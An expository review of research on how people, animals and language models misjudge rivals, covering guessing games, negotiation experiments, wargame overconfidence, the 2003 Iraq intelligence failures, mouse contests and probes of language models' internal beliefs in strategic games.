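Outside a laboratory, people have to judge for themselves how sophisticated a rival is. Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) argue in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* that people start from their own perspective and tend to stop adjusting once they reach an estimate that seems plausible, which leaves it too close to their own view. In their experiments, people relied more on their own perspective under time pressure and less when they stood to gain by being accurate. If so, the self-projection weight in Gurney's model should vary with the situation, and a leader who has an hour to assess an enemy may project more of himself onto the enemy than one who has a month.

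The tendency may also depend on whom people have in mind. Bauer and Wolff (2018), in *Biases in Beliefs*, found that people believed others were similar to themselves when they thought about everybody else or an unspecified individual. People may therefore be more likely to make this error when they estimate "the enemy" in general than when they estimate a particular commander, although the experiments did not involve commanders.

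A player who assumes that his rival reasons exactly as he does has no stable choice in the original 11–20 game. Whatever number he plans to ask for, he expects the rival to ask for the same, and he would then do better with a different number. In Alaoui and Penta's version, the bonus for a tie makes 11 the best reply to 11, so the chain of reasoning can end there. The students in Tel Aviv who explained their choices by stepwise reasoning avoided this regress. They may have started from their own reasoning, but they assumed that the rival was one step behind them.

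### Low ability or a low estimate of the rival

A player who takes few steps of reasoning may be unable to take more, or may believe that more would be wasted. The experiments contain evidence of both. When students played against computers that chose at random, the instructions said exactly how the computers chose, so beliefs about how deeply the opponents reasoned cannot explain the students' mistakes. Anyone able to take one step should have chosen about 32, but only about half the students came close. The others either could not work out the answer or did not try hard enough in an experiment that took less than ten minutes.

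Agranov and colleagues cite further evidence from Grosskopf and Nagel (2008), who studied the guessing game with only two players. The lower number then always wins, because two thirds of the average is closer to it than to the higher number. A player who chooses 0 therefore cannot lose, whatever the opponent chooses. Most people still chose higher numbers in the early rounds, which a low opinion of the opponent cannot explain.

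Among students who did reason, however, taking few steps often reflected a low estimate of the opponent's reasoning. About half of all students took at least one step, whether they played against computers or other students, but 26% of all students took two or three steps against other students. Someone who saw only the games against computers might conclude that none of these students could take more than one step.

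Adjusting to an opponent may be a separate skill from reasoning deeply. Agranov and colleagues describe an experiment by Georganas and co-workers in which people played against whoever had scored highest or lowest on a quiz about strategic thinking. Some changed their play against the stronger opponent, but neither their own quiz scores nor their usual depth of reasoning predicted who did.

The simulations avoid these difficulties because a programmer can read off the rival's true depth of reasoning, the focal agent's belief about it and the resulting action. But simulated agents make only the errors that their design allows, so they show how a misjudgment can cause a loss, not how often people misjudge. In the human experiments, researchers record what each side chose but usually have to infer how deeply either side reasoned. Agranov and colleagues, and Alaoui and Penta, changed the students'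 estimates by giving them information about their opponents, then judged the change by the numbers the students chose.

That inference works only if people act on what they believe. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), whose results Agranov and colleagues also report, asked people in 14 two-player games to choose an action and to state what they expected the other player to do. The players' actions were inconsistent with their stated beliefs up to 40% of the time.

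## Human experiments on missed settlements and misplaced confidence

Two sides can miss a good settlement because each misjudges what the other wants. Psychologists who study negotiation test whether people see that a deal good for both sides exists, not whether the conflict is tractable. In a typical experiment, the researchers give each negotiator a list showing how many points each outcome is worth to them. Anyone who saw both lists could pick out the best deals in a minute, but each negotiator sees only their own.

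This design lets the researchers observe the truth, the estimate and the action together. They wrote both negotiators' lists, can ask each negotiator to guess the other's, and can score the deal the two reach.

### The assumption of opposed interests

Suppose A and B dispute a port and some farmland. A values the port at 70 and the farmland at 30, while B values the port at 30 and the farmland at 70. A assumes that anything it gains is an equal loss to B, which would mean that B also values the port at 70.

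| Agreement | Worth to A | Worth to B | What A thinks it is worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both evenly | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A takes the port, B the farmland | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| A takes the farmland, B the port | 30 | 30 | 70 |

A would happily take the port and leave B the farmland, but doesn't propose this because it expects B to prefer an even split. B makes the same mistake about A. They split both, and each gets 50 when it could have had 70.

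The same assumption can make a fight look unavoidable. Suppose the winner of a fight would take everything, fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 10, and each side puts its own chance of winning at 0.65. Each then expects 55 from a fight. If there were only 100 to share, no agreement could give both sides 55, so their mutual optimism would rule out a settlement. But exchanging the port for the farmland gives each side 70, which both would accept over fighting. They may still fight because neither sees that this settlement exists.

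In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) reported two studies in which most negotiators initially expected the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many learned during the negotiation that both sides could gain. Most of this learning happened in the first few minutes, and negotiators who learned early earned more than those who learned late.

The evidence for the initial belief comes from negotiators' judgments and remarks as well as their deals. In *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990), Thompson and Hastie drew on numerical estimates, rating scales and the remarks of negotiators who thought aloud. From the remarks, they identified six ways in which the perceptions of accurate and biased negotiators differed after five minutes. They concluded that a novice's false belief need not do harm if the novice can disprove it early.

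However, Thompson and Hastie did not control which negotiators learned early. Skilled negotiators may both ask better questions and drive better bargains, in which case accuracy would go with higher earnings even if it contributed little to them.

### Agreements that both sides would give up

The two sides may even want the same thing without realising it. Suppose A and B both want troops to leave the border in spring, but each believes the other wants autumn. A proposes summer as a compromise and B accepts, though either could have had spring by asking for it.

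Thompson and Hastie call this the incompatibility error, and they call the mistake about the port and the farmland the fixed-sum error. They found that the two errors appear to be unrelated. One possible reason is that self-projection, or assuming that a rival wants what you want, leads to the fixed-sum error but prevents the incompatibility error. A side that projects its own priorities will think its rival also cares most about the port, but if it projects its wishes about the troops, it will be right.

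*Mythical Fixed Pie* (2017), a teaching article, describes a simulated negotiation over eight issues in which Thompson gave both sides the same preference on two issues. In 39% of pairs, the negotiators failed to agree on the outcome they both preferred for at least one of those two. Even those who did agree on it often thought they had beaten the other side. A good deal is therefore weak evidence that the negotiators understood each other.

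A bad deal is also weak evidence that the two sides misread each other. If A knows that both sides want spring, it may pretend to want autumn so that it can "concede" spring in return for the port. If B does not give way, they may end up with summer, and an observer who saw only the agreement would mistake A's failed bluff for a misreading of B.

An agreement is lose-lose if both sides would have preferred another one that was available to them. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and concluded that such agreements are pervasive, so the result does not depend on one simulation or one group of students. But it does depend on how researchers design the task. They include issues on which both sides can gain, so anyone who assumes opposed interests is wrong. Outside the laboratory, some disputes are over a fixed amount,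 and a negotiator who has mostly met those may have good reason to expect another. The experiments show that people miss shared interests that exist, but not how often real rivals have such interests.

### Stakes, strangers and students

*They saw a negotiation* reports three experiments with people who watched a negotiation instead of taking part. In the first, observers who favoured neither side were more likely than the negotiators to notice that the two sides wanted the same thing. In the second, high involvement made neutral observers more accurate but made observers who favoured one side less accurate. The third experiment replicated this. These results bear indirectly on the common objection that people in a laboratory have too little at stake to think hard about the other side. An observer's involvement is much milder than a general's, but the results give no reason to expect that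 higher stakes would make someone who has taken a side more accurate.

Another objection is that the negotiators are usually strangers. *The Influence of Experience on Negotiation Performance* (Thompson, 1990) found that familiarity with the other party did not affect performance. *Relationships, goal incompatibility, and communal orientation relationships in negotiations* (Thompson and DeHarpport, 1998) concluded that the effect of friendship depends on the friends' general attitude to relationships and on whether they see their goals as incompatible, which is the belief that experimenters want to explain.

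In Thompson's experiment on negotiating experience, practice helped negotiators improve only if the tasks let each side give way on one issue to gain on another. Improvement was associated with more accurate judgments of the other party and with higher aspirations. A diplomat who has spent a career negotiating over single figures may therefore have learned little about finding such trades.

The objection to student samples is harder to dismiss. In *Negotiation behavior and outcomes*, a review of the field, Thompson (1990) found that personality seemed to matter little, but warned that this might be partly because the people in the samples were so alike. We can learn little about an unusually suspicious or trusting leader from an average over similar students.

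Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, came closer to changing what negotiators believe. They compared negotiations between two individuals with ones in which at least one side was a team. When a team took part, the two sides exchanged more information, judged each other's interests more accurately and earned more between them. Because information exchange and accuracy improved together, the comparison does not show how much of the extra profit came from better judgments. Friendship did not help here either, since teams of friends judged less accurately than teams of non-friends.

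Both teams and individuals also believed that a team has an advantage over a single opponent, but the results did not support this. Having a team present increased the total the two sides divided, but did not give the team a larger share at the individual's expense.

### Imagining another mind and asking about it

Someone who wants to understand a rival better might try to see the conflict through the rival's eyes. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley described eight tests of understanding another person to 336 people online, and 68% predicted that those told to put themselves in the other person's shoes would do better than those given no such instruction. The researchers then ran 25 experiments and found no consistent evidence that the instruction helped.

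In the first 15 experiments, people judged strangers from pictures or videos. They named the emotion in a face or posture, distinguished real smiles from fake ones, or decided whether someone was lying. People told to take the stranger's perspective tried harder and took longer, but were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect varied between experiments. In one run of the smile test, the instruction lowered the average score from 13.7 to 12.2 out of 20, and in another it raised the score from 12.4 to 14.1.

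The lie test is the closest to a conflict. People watched ten answers, five of them false, so guessing by coin toss would get 5 right on average. Those told to take the speaker's perspective got an average of 4.8 right but thought they had got 7.0. Those not given this instruction got an average of 4.9 right but thought they had got 6.4.

The next nine experiments used people who knew something about each other, such as couples, or strangers who had just talked. Again the instruction did not improve accuracy, and it reduced accuracy on one of three measures. People were greatly overconfident whether or not they received the instruction. In one experiment, they predicted how their partners would rate 37 activities on a seven-point scale. Those without the instruction thought they had got about 24 ratings exactly right, but they had got 12.

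Only one of the nine gave people conflicting interests. MBA students played either a manager who expected promotion or a senior partner who doubted it. After a 20-minute appraisal, each guessed how likely the other thought the promotion was. Their guesses were off by an average of 25 to 28 percentage points with the instruction, depending on the role, and 21 to 22 without it. The difference was not statistically significant for either role.

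The instruction did reduce self-projection in a version of the Sally-Anne task for adults. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container, and her sister moves it to a red one while Vicki is out. Adults who received no instruction put the chance that Vicki would look first in the red container at 21% to 39% on average, depending on the experiment. Those told to take Vicki's perspective put it at 17% to 30%. Projecting one's own knowledge is always a mistake in this task, so reducing it makes people more accurate.

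With real people, self-projection is often useful. Eyal and colleagues cite a study by Hoch (1987) in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that their spouses agreed with them. In seven of their own experiments, Eyal and colleagues told some people to make the same assumption, which made their predictions much more self-centred but not significantly less accurate. In Gurney's model, then, a high weight on self-projection may do little harm when two minds are alike but a lot when they differ.

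The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. The participants were 104 couples, with members aged 19 to 72, who had been together for ten years on average, so the common criticism that studies rely on students and strangers does not apply. One member of each couple predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. The partner answered in words, so the predictor still had to convert the answers into ratings.

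| What the predictor did first | Exactly right (of 20) | Thought exactly right | Confidence (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 4.9 | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 | 7.1 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 14.5 | 7.0 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 | 7.6 |

Asking made people more accurate, but only about the statements they had discussed. Someone who learns a rival's view of the port may learn nothing about its view of the farmland. Imagining the partner's day increased the average error and did not significantly change the number of exact answers.

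People who had asked about everything were almost twice as accurate as those who had no special instruction, yet confidence ratings did not differ significantly among the five groups. Eyal and colleagues write that imagining the partner's perspective increased confidence, but the table offers little support for this. The number of answers people thought they had right went up slightly, their confidence rating went down slightly, and neither change was statistically reliable. It is safer to conclude that confidence stayed about the same while accuracy changed, so people's confidence can be as detached from the truth as an agent's in ToM-U.

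Asking may have helped partly because the conversation influenced the couple's later answers. Couples who had discussed all the statements gave more similar opinions afterwards than couples who had not, and someone who has just stated an opinion aloud may be more likely to repeat it on paper. The result is hard to apply to a conflict mainly because these partners had no reason to lie, whereas Fearon's rivals do. If A tells B that it cares most about the port, B may demand more in return for it. Eyal and colleagues recommend asking people in a situation where they can answer honestly, but rivals usually aren't in one.

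In competitive negotiations that Epley and co-workers studied in 2006, people who adopted an opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be, an error close to assuming that the two sides' interests are opposed. Eyal and colleagues cite other experiments in which taking the other side's perspective improved deals for both sides. They point out that this could happen without any gain in insight, for instance because perspective taking makes people more willing to cooperate.

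Learning about a rival's situation may help more than studying the rival's manner. In an experiment by Zhou and co-workers, people guessed how someone felt about a series of images. They were far more accurate when they saw the images than when they watched the person's face, but they greatly overestimated how well they could read the face. Similarly, according to *Misperceiving negotiation counterparts*, bargaining positions largely determine how people negotiate, yet negotiators explain each other's behaviour mainly by personality. If a seller refuses to lower the price because of a better offer elsewhere, a buyer who doesn't know about the offer may decide that the seller is stubborn. The buyer may then become hostile, and if the seller responds in kind, the buyer's judgment can seem to be confirmed.

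### Expecting to win and choosing to attack

Unlike these experiments, *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), by Johnson, McDermott and co-workers, gave people the option of going to war. Players led imaginary countries in a dispute, after predicting how well they would do compared with the other players. On the whole, they expected to do better than the others, which they could not all do. Those with higher expectations were more likely to launch an unprovoked attack.

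The correlation between expectations and attacks in this game does not show that high expectations caused the attacks. Men were both more overconfident and more likely to attack than women, which could produce a correlation by itself. Suppose that in a hypothetical group of 100 men and 100 women, 60 of the men and 30 of the women expect to do very well, and that 40% of the men and 10% of the women attack, whatever they expect. Of the 90 people with high expectations, 27 attack, or 30%. Of the other 110, 23 attack, or 21%. Expectations predict attacks in the whole group even though they don't affect anyone's decision to attack.

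Comparing men only with men and women only with women would rule out this explanation but not others. People who enjoy risk may be both more hopeful and more aggressive. Deciding to attack could also make players more confident, if they think attacking is the winning strategy. To test whether confidence causes attacks, researchers could tell randomly chosen players that they had done brilliantly in a practice round and see whether these players attacked more often than the others.

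The players' prediction is also a rough substitute for the estimate in bargaining theory. A player who expects to finish near the top of a large group has not given his chances against the particular rival across the border. He might expect to do so by making peace and investing the savings, or he might attack a rival he considers stronger because he fears being attacked first. To test for mutual optimism, researchers would have to ask both players to estimate their chances against each other before either moved.

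The correlation also doesn't show that overconfident players lost anything by attacking. Johnson and Fowler argue that overconfidence can be advantageous, and Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) argue the same from a simulation of war in *Fortune Favours the Bold*.

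## Records of wars and animal contests

Investigators can rarely check both sides' estimates in a war against the facts, because a government that survives usually keeps its secrets. The 2003 Iraq war is an exception. That March, a coalition led by the United States invaded Iraq and overthrew its president, Saddam Hussein. American researchers then studied captured documents and recordings and questioned Saddam's ministers and generals. Inspectors searched for the chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that American leaders had accused him of hiding or trying to build.

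### The American estimate of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). But inspectors from the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had given up its biological programme by 1996. They found no good evidence that Iraq had restarted any of these programmes (Iraq Survey Group, 2004, *Regime Strategic Intent*).

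The Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once the United Nations lifted its sanctions, and that Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. In Kato's terms, the agencies were wrong about Iraq's capability at the time, but anyone who distrusted Saddam's intentions was largely right.

President Bush appointed a commission to find out what had gone wrong. According to a summary in Salon (2005), it found that the agencies had collected little good information, made serious errors in analysing it and failed to make clear how much they were assuming. According to a review published by the CIA, another cause was that analysts relied heavily on information from before late 1998, when UN inspectors left Iraq.

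In conclusions reproduced by OnTheIssues, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that analysts had sometimes based one judgment on another without accounting for the uncertainty in the earlier one. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a factory can make nerve agent, 80% sure that it does so if it can, and 80% sure that the army has received the nerve agent if the factory makes it. The analyst should then be only 51% sure that the army has nerve agent from this factory. An analyst who treats each judgment as certain before making the next will still be 80% sure at the end.

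Analysts also misread some of the new information they got. Kevin Woods and colleagues give an example in the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a study for the American military. In late 2002, Saddam began trying to convince the United Nations that he had no banned weapons, and his forces started removing traces of old programmes. The United States intercepted a conversation in which one commander in the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented this as evidence that Iraq was hiding such weapons. Woods and colleagues think the order was probably part of the clean-up.

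Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, so the analysts had good reason to be suspicious before they heard the message. But the message may have given them no evidence either way. Suppose an analyst already put the chance that Iraq had nerve agents at 80%. If a government hiding weapons and a government clearing out old paperwork were equally likely to give this order, the analyst should have stayed at 80% after hearing it, and after hearing ten more like it.

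These errors are relevant to the decision to invade, but the inquiries provide little evidence of how much they influenced it. Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, acknowledged that Congress might not have authorised force if it had received correct information, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*, but this was a guess made in hindsight. According to The Vindicator's *Intelligence Report*, the president's commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence.

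### Saddam's estimates of his enemy and his army

Saddam did not expect the United States to invade as far as Baghdad. He judged armies largely by how many deaths they would accept, and by that measure the Americans looked weak. They had left Vietnam after losing 58,000 soldiers, while Iraq had lost 51,000 in a single battle against Iran. Since the 1991 Gulf War, the United States had usually answered Iraqi provocations with air strikes. He was also confident that France and Russia, which had large contracts in Iraq, would prevent an invasion. If war came anyway, he thought the worst outcome would be air attacks and an occupation of the south.

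Saddam overestimated his own forces because his subordinates were afraid to tell him the truth. One general told Woods and colleagues that at a conference in 1995 he had warned Saddam that Iraq could not match American technology and should prepare for guerrilla war. Saddam was furious, and the other speakers changed their reports. The air force had planned to say that it would be finished by the end of 1996, but instead reported that it would grow stronger.

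The false reports continued during the war. In late March 2003, a military adviser visited the town of As-Samawa, where local officials had initially claimed 120,000 fighters. They told him that 30,000 loyal fighters remained, but he could not find even 3,000. On 30 March, when American tanks were already about a hundred miles from Baghdad, Saddam's secretary instructed the foreign minister to tell France and Russia that Iraq was winning and would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal.

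Saddam's fear of a coup also weakened his defences. He kept his commanders from coordinating with each other and refused to give the army maps of Baghdad. These precautions made more sense given his belief that the Americans would stop short of the capital. But Iraq had a long history of coups, so he might have done much the same even if he had expected them to reach Baghdad.

His decision not to burn the oil wells is equally hard to interpret. In one place, Woods and colleagues attribute it to his belief that the regime would survive and need the oil. In another, they report that he worried about morale and how history would judge him.

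Better military decisions would probably not have saved Saddam. One general proposed fighting in the cities, which Woods and colleagues think would have caused more coalition casualties without changing the result. Saddam's misjudgment of American intentions may have done him more harm before the war, when he still had something to bargain with. He wanted the United States to believe that he had no banned weapons, but he also wanted Iran and Israel to fear that he did. If he had expected an invasion, he would have had more reason to remove all doubt about the weapons.

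Part of the evidence for this bluff comes from Ali Hassan al-Majid, a close adviser known as "Chemical Ali". He said Saddam told colleagues that Iraq had no such weapons but refused to dispel all doubt, because Israel might attack if he did. The Iraq Survey Group considered al-Majid a poor witness and wrote that he never gave substantial information. But for months after the war, several other officials still thought Iraq might have hidden weapons, and at least one said the confidence of Western governments had helped persuade him.

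### Whether correct estimates would have prevented the war

American leaders might have invaded even if they had known that Iraq had no banned weapons. If they expected Saddam to rebuild his arsenal later, they faced Fearon's commitment problem, since Iraq could not credibly promise to stay disarmed. The Survey Group's findings give this explanation some support. By the end of 1999, Iraq was close to escaping the sanctions in practice, and it earned about $11 billion outside the UN's controls between the early 1990s and the war.

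Other findings count against it. The Survey Group found no written plan for reviving the weapons and no group of officials assigned to prepare one. It based its view of Saddam's intentions largely on what his lieutenants understood from his occasional remarks. Iraq's nuclear expertise had decayed since 1991. UN inspectors had returned in late 2002, and in early March 2003 Iraq began destroying missiles that the United Nations had just prohibited. An agreement to keep inspectors in Iraq might have made a promise to disarm more credible, at least while they stayed.

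Under the commitment explanation, American leaders would still have had to estimate what Saddam would do without sanctions, how quickly he could do it and how long inspections would last. An error in any of these estimates could have led to war as easily as an error about existing weapons.

Another possibility is that American leaders wanted to overthrow Saddam for reasons that did not depend on his weapons. Jay Rockefeller, a Democratic senator, accused the administration of presenting unsubstantiated and even non-existent intelligence as fact, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*. If he was right, the administration's public statements don't reliably show what its leaders believed. But people also exaggerate the evidence for things they believe, so the accusation doesn't show that those leaders would have invaded regardless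 of what they thought about Saddam's weapons.

### Crises that did not become wars

A case like Iraq attracts attention because bargaining failed, but leaders can misjudge each other just as badly without going to war. In October 1994, Saddam sent two Republican Guard divisions towards Kuwait. The United States rushed troops to the region, the UN Security Council condemned the move, and he pulled back. Other governments concluded that their firmness had impressed him, but Woods and colleagues report that he mocked the great powers for responding with a "memo". A list of wars would leave out this crisis, even though the two sides drew opposite lessons from it.

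Studying only wars makes it easy to blame misjudgments for wars they did not cause. Suppose leaders badly misjudge their rivals in 80 of 100 crises, and one crisis in ten ends in war whether leaders are right or wrong. Eight of the ten wars will then follow a misjudgment, even though the misjudgments made no difference. To discover this, an investigator would have to compare all 100 crises, including the 72 in which leaders were wrong but kept the peace and the 20 in which they were right.

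Knowing how a war ended also affects what people say about it. Charles Duelfer, who oversaw the Survey Group's report, called Iraq's readmission of UN inspectors a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles, according to PBS (2004). Yet he had expected more weapons than were found.

Iraqi officers gave conflicting accounts of what they had expected. The army chief of staff said that no Iraqi leader had believed the coalition would reach Baghdad. The director of military intelligence said that most knowledgeable Iraqis outside Saddam's inner circle had secretly expected an occupation. Either man may have misremembered or had reason to mislead. The Survey Group found that many detainees feared prosecution and shifted blame to people who were dead or absent. Orders and recordings from before the war are better evidence because the people who made them did not know the outcome. The story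 of the 1995 conference is weaker evidence because it comes from the general who gave the warning and makes him look good.

### How animals decide when to give up

Biologists can avoid the selection problem by arranging encounters between animals and recording those that end without a fight. But they have to infer what the animals believe from behaviour, such as how long a contest lasts.

An animal that uses self-assessment fights until it reaches its own limit, whatever its rival is like. An animal that uses mutual assessment compares itself with its rival and gives up if it judges itself weaker. Because an animal that relies only on self-assessment makes no estimate of its rival, a long and damaging fight does not necessarily show that an animal misjudged its rival.

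In the following example, an animal using self-assessment can fight for one minute per unit of strength, so the contest ends when the weaker animal reaches its limit. Under mutual assessment, the contest lasts ten minutes minus one minute per unit of difference in strength, because smaller differences take longer to detect.

| Loser's strength | Winner's strength | Minutes under self-assessment | Minutes under mutual assessment |
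|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

If the loser's strength stays at 4, a stronger winner shortens the contest only under mutual assessment. Closely matched animals fight longer when both are stronger only under self-assessment.

Longer fights between closely matched animals are not enough to show that the animals compare their strengths. Under both models, a loser with a strength of 8 lasts longer against a winner with a strength of 9 than a loser with a strength of 4 does. A biologist who looked only at the difference in strength might mistake the stronger loser's greater stamina for evidence of comparison.

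Injuries complicate the test further. A stronger winner may hit harder, so the loser reaches its own limit sooner even if it never assesses the winner. Biologists call this cumulative assessment, and it can produce contest durations similar to those under mutual assessment.

In *All by Myself?*, a meta-analysis of animal contests, Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto (2019) found stronger support for self-assessment than for mutual assessment. Mutual optimism, which requires each side to assess the other, may therefore not explain many animal fights. The overall result does not rule out mutual assessment in particular species.

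### Beliefs in fighting mice

In *A normative theory of social conflict*, Shuvaev, Amelchenko and colleagues (2023) used data from 134 male mice to test models in which animals form beliefs about their rivals. The experimenters housed mice of similar weight in pairs, separated by a perforated partition, and removed the partition for ten minutes a day. Most mice attacked at first, but after two or three days one mouse had become dominant in most pairs.

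The experimenters then moved each loser to the cage of an unfamiliar winner every day. Losers remained submissive and winners remained aggressive, although their weights no longer matched. After 20 days, the experimenters paired some winners with other winners and losers with other losers, and new winners and losers emerged within two days.

In the model, each mouse chooses whether to attack or defend. If both defend, neither gains or loses. If one attacks and the other defends, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses a small amount. If both attack, they fight, and the winner gains 1 while the other loses a larger amount. The model fitted the mice's behaviour best when these losses were about 0.3 for defending against an attack and 3 for losing a fight.

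With these values, a mouse that is certain its rival will attack should fight back only if its chance of winning is above about 68%. A mouse with an even chance of winning should attack if it thinks the chance of the rival attacking is below about 59%. Its best action therefore depends partly on how strong the rival thinks each of them is.

In the best model, each mouse had beliefs about its own strength, its rival's strength and its rival's beliefs about both, and it revised these beliefs after each encounter. Shuvaev and colleagues fitted the models to 52 mice and tested them on the other 82. The table shows how many times more probable a test mouse's record was, on average, under the best model than under each alternative. These ratios are calculated here from the published differences in fit.

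| Alternative model | Advantage of the best model |
|---|---|
| Mice learn the value of attacking or defending from rewards alone | 1.3 times |
| Mice have no beliefs about the rival's beliefs | 1.4 times |
| Mice never revise their initial beliefs | 2.8 times |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the first two were modest for any one mouse. The data more strongly support the idea that experience changes how mice fight than the idea that mice think about what their rivals believe. The main comparisons also did not include a model with deeper reasoning.

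A mouse's own weight helped to predict its behaviour, but the fit suggested that mice learned about a rival's strength mainly from the rival's actions, not its weight. This is partly consistent with the meta-analysis, because a mouse that meets a stranger starts with a better estimate of its own strength than of the stranger's. However, Shuvaev and colleagues modelled whether a mouse attacks, while the duration studies concern when an animal gives up.

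Shuvaev and colleagues inferred the mice's beliefs, which are part of their model, from the same kind of behaviour that the beliefs are meant to explain. Testing the model on new mice guards against memorising the data, but it cannot show that the beliefs exist. Repeated defeat might make a mouse fear every rival without giving it any belief about their relative strength. The model that learns from rewards alone is a simple version of this idea, and its poorer fit does not rule out a better version.

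Shuvaev and colleagues also measured brain activity in 54 mice from the experiment and 18 controls, using a gene that becomes active when neurons do. In some small volumes of the brain, activity was correlated with beliefs from the best model, the model without beliefs about beliefs, or both. In 79% of these volumes, it was correlated only with beliefs from the best model. But the method measures each mouse only once, and a mouse that has lost for 20 days probably differs from a winner in stress and injuries too. Those differences could produce the same correlations even if the mouse has no beliefs about its rival.

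## Language models in games with a known hidden state

Researchers cannot check a general's account of what he expected against his thoughts, but they can come closer with a language model, a program trained to continue text. They can have it play a game with a secret, such as a rival's card, that the software records. They can then ask the model what it thinks the secret is and see which move it makes. Unlike historians of the Iraq war, they can also replay the same situation with one detail changed.

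Researchers therefore know the true hidden state and the model's action for certain. They are less sure of the model's estimate, because the estimate it outputs when asked may not be the one that guides its move. If the model's developers have published its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), researchers can also examine what it computes in choosing a move.

Four studies from 2026 use this approach. They use different games and mostly different models, so a difference between their results could come from the game or the model.

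| Game | Hidden from the model | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix games, Kuhn poker, The Chameleon | The rival's strategy, card or role | Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, gpt-oss 20B |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Which of five strategies the rival follows | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
| Hide-and-seek | The rival's belief and next move | Qwen2.5 in several sizes, GPT-5.4 |
| Regent Chess | Which piece the rival cannot afford to lose | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |

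### Reading an estimate from inside a model

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used the first group of games in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* In the matrix games, the model and a rival each choose A or B in each round. The model sees the payoffs and all past moves, but not the fixed probabilities with which the rival chooses. In their version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet on who has the highest. In The Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they all vote on who doesn't know the word.

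Sobotka and colleagues measured the model's estimate by asking for it and by using a linear probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's internal state. As a model processes a prompt, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. The probe multiplies each number in a list by a weight, adds the results and uses the logistic function to convert the sum into a probability. For example, if the list is just 2 and −1 and the weights are 0.5 and −1, the sum is 2, which becomes a probability of 0.88. Researchers find the weights by training the probe, without changing the model, on games where they know the hidden fact. They then test the probe on new games.

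The probes read the model's internal state just before it named its move. They were more accurate than the model's own answers for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where Sobotka and colleagues used a cruder method because they could not train an ordinary probe.

A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can recover the hidden fact from the model's internal state. It does not show that the model uses this information or believes anything in the ordinary sense. Sobotka and colleagues call the probe's output an "internal belief", but they define this as the most accurate estimate a linear formula can extract. They chose linear formulas partly because every component that reads the model's internal state begins with a linear calculation. The model's next step could therefore easily use whatever the probe finds.

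A probe might also compute the answer from information that the model has merely copied from the prompt. To check this, the researchers fitted the same kind of formula directly to the payoffs and moves in the prompt. This formula did nearly as well as the probe only at estimating the rival's strategy, which requires little more than counting how often the rival has chosen A. It did little better than chance at finding a game's equilibrium or telling which of two types the rival was, so the model had done some of the computation for those facts.

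The comparison between the probe and the model's spoken answers is still uneven. In the matrix games, the probe learned from about 2,600 labeled games, while the model answered without any examples. Some of the probe's advantage may come from this training.

Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the estimates change correctly as evidence arrives. In one of their prompts, the rival is either a type that chooses A 28% of the time or one that chooses it 63% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each A multiplies the odds of the first type by 0.28/0.63, or 4/9. An agent that starts by giving the first type a 50% probability should therefore lower it to 31% after seeing one A. An agent that adjusts the log odds by only half the correct amount would lower it to 40%.

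They correlated the actual adjustments with the correct ones across hundreds of games. For the probed estimates, the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games, and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon. Llama's early adjustments in the matrix games were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. Spoken beliefs started out less consistent with Bayes' rule than the probed estimates and also got worse. An agent with this fault would be slow to correct a mistaken first impression of its rival, even if it kept collecting good evidence.

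### From the estimate to the move

Sobotka and colleagues calculated that in about 95% of the matrix games, the model would have had a higher expected payoff if it had made the best reply to the estimate decoded from its internal state. They call this a belief-action gap.

The figure is a count of games and doesn't measure the size of the gain. It compares the best reply with the probabilities the model gave to each move, so even a model that chose the better move 99% of the time would have something to gain. The average payoffs are more informative. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best reply to the rival's true strategy scores 100, Llama scored 34. The best reply to its decoded estimate would have scored about 97, calculated here from Sobotka and colleagues' percentages. The models still fell short when the researchers counted only the models' most likely moves.

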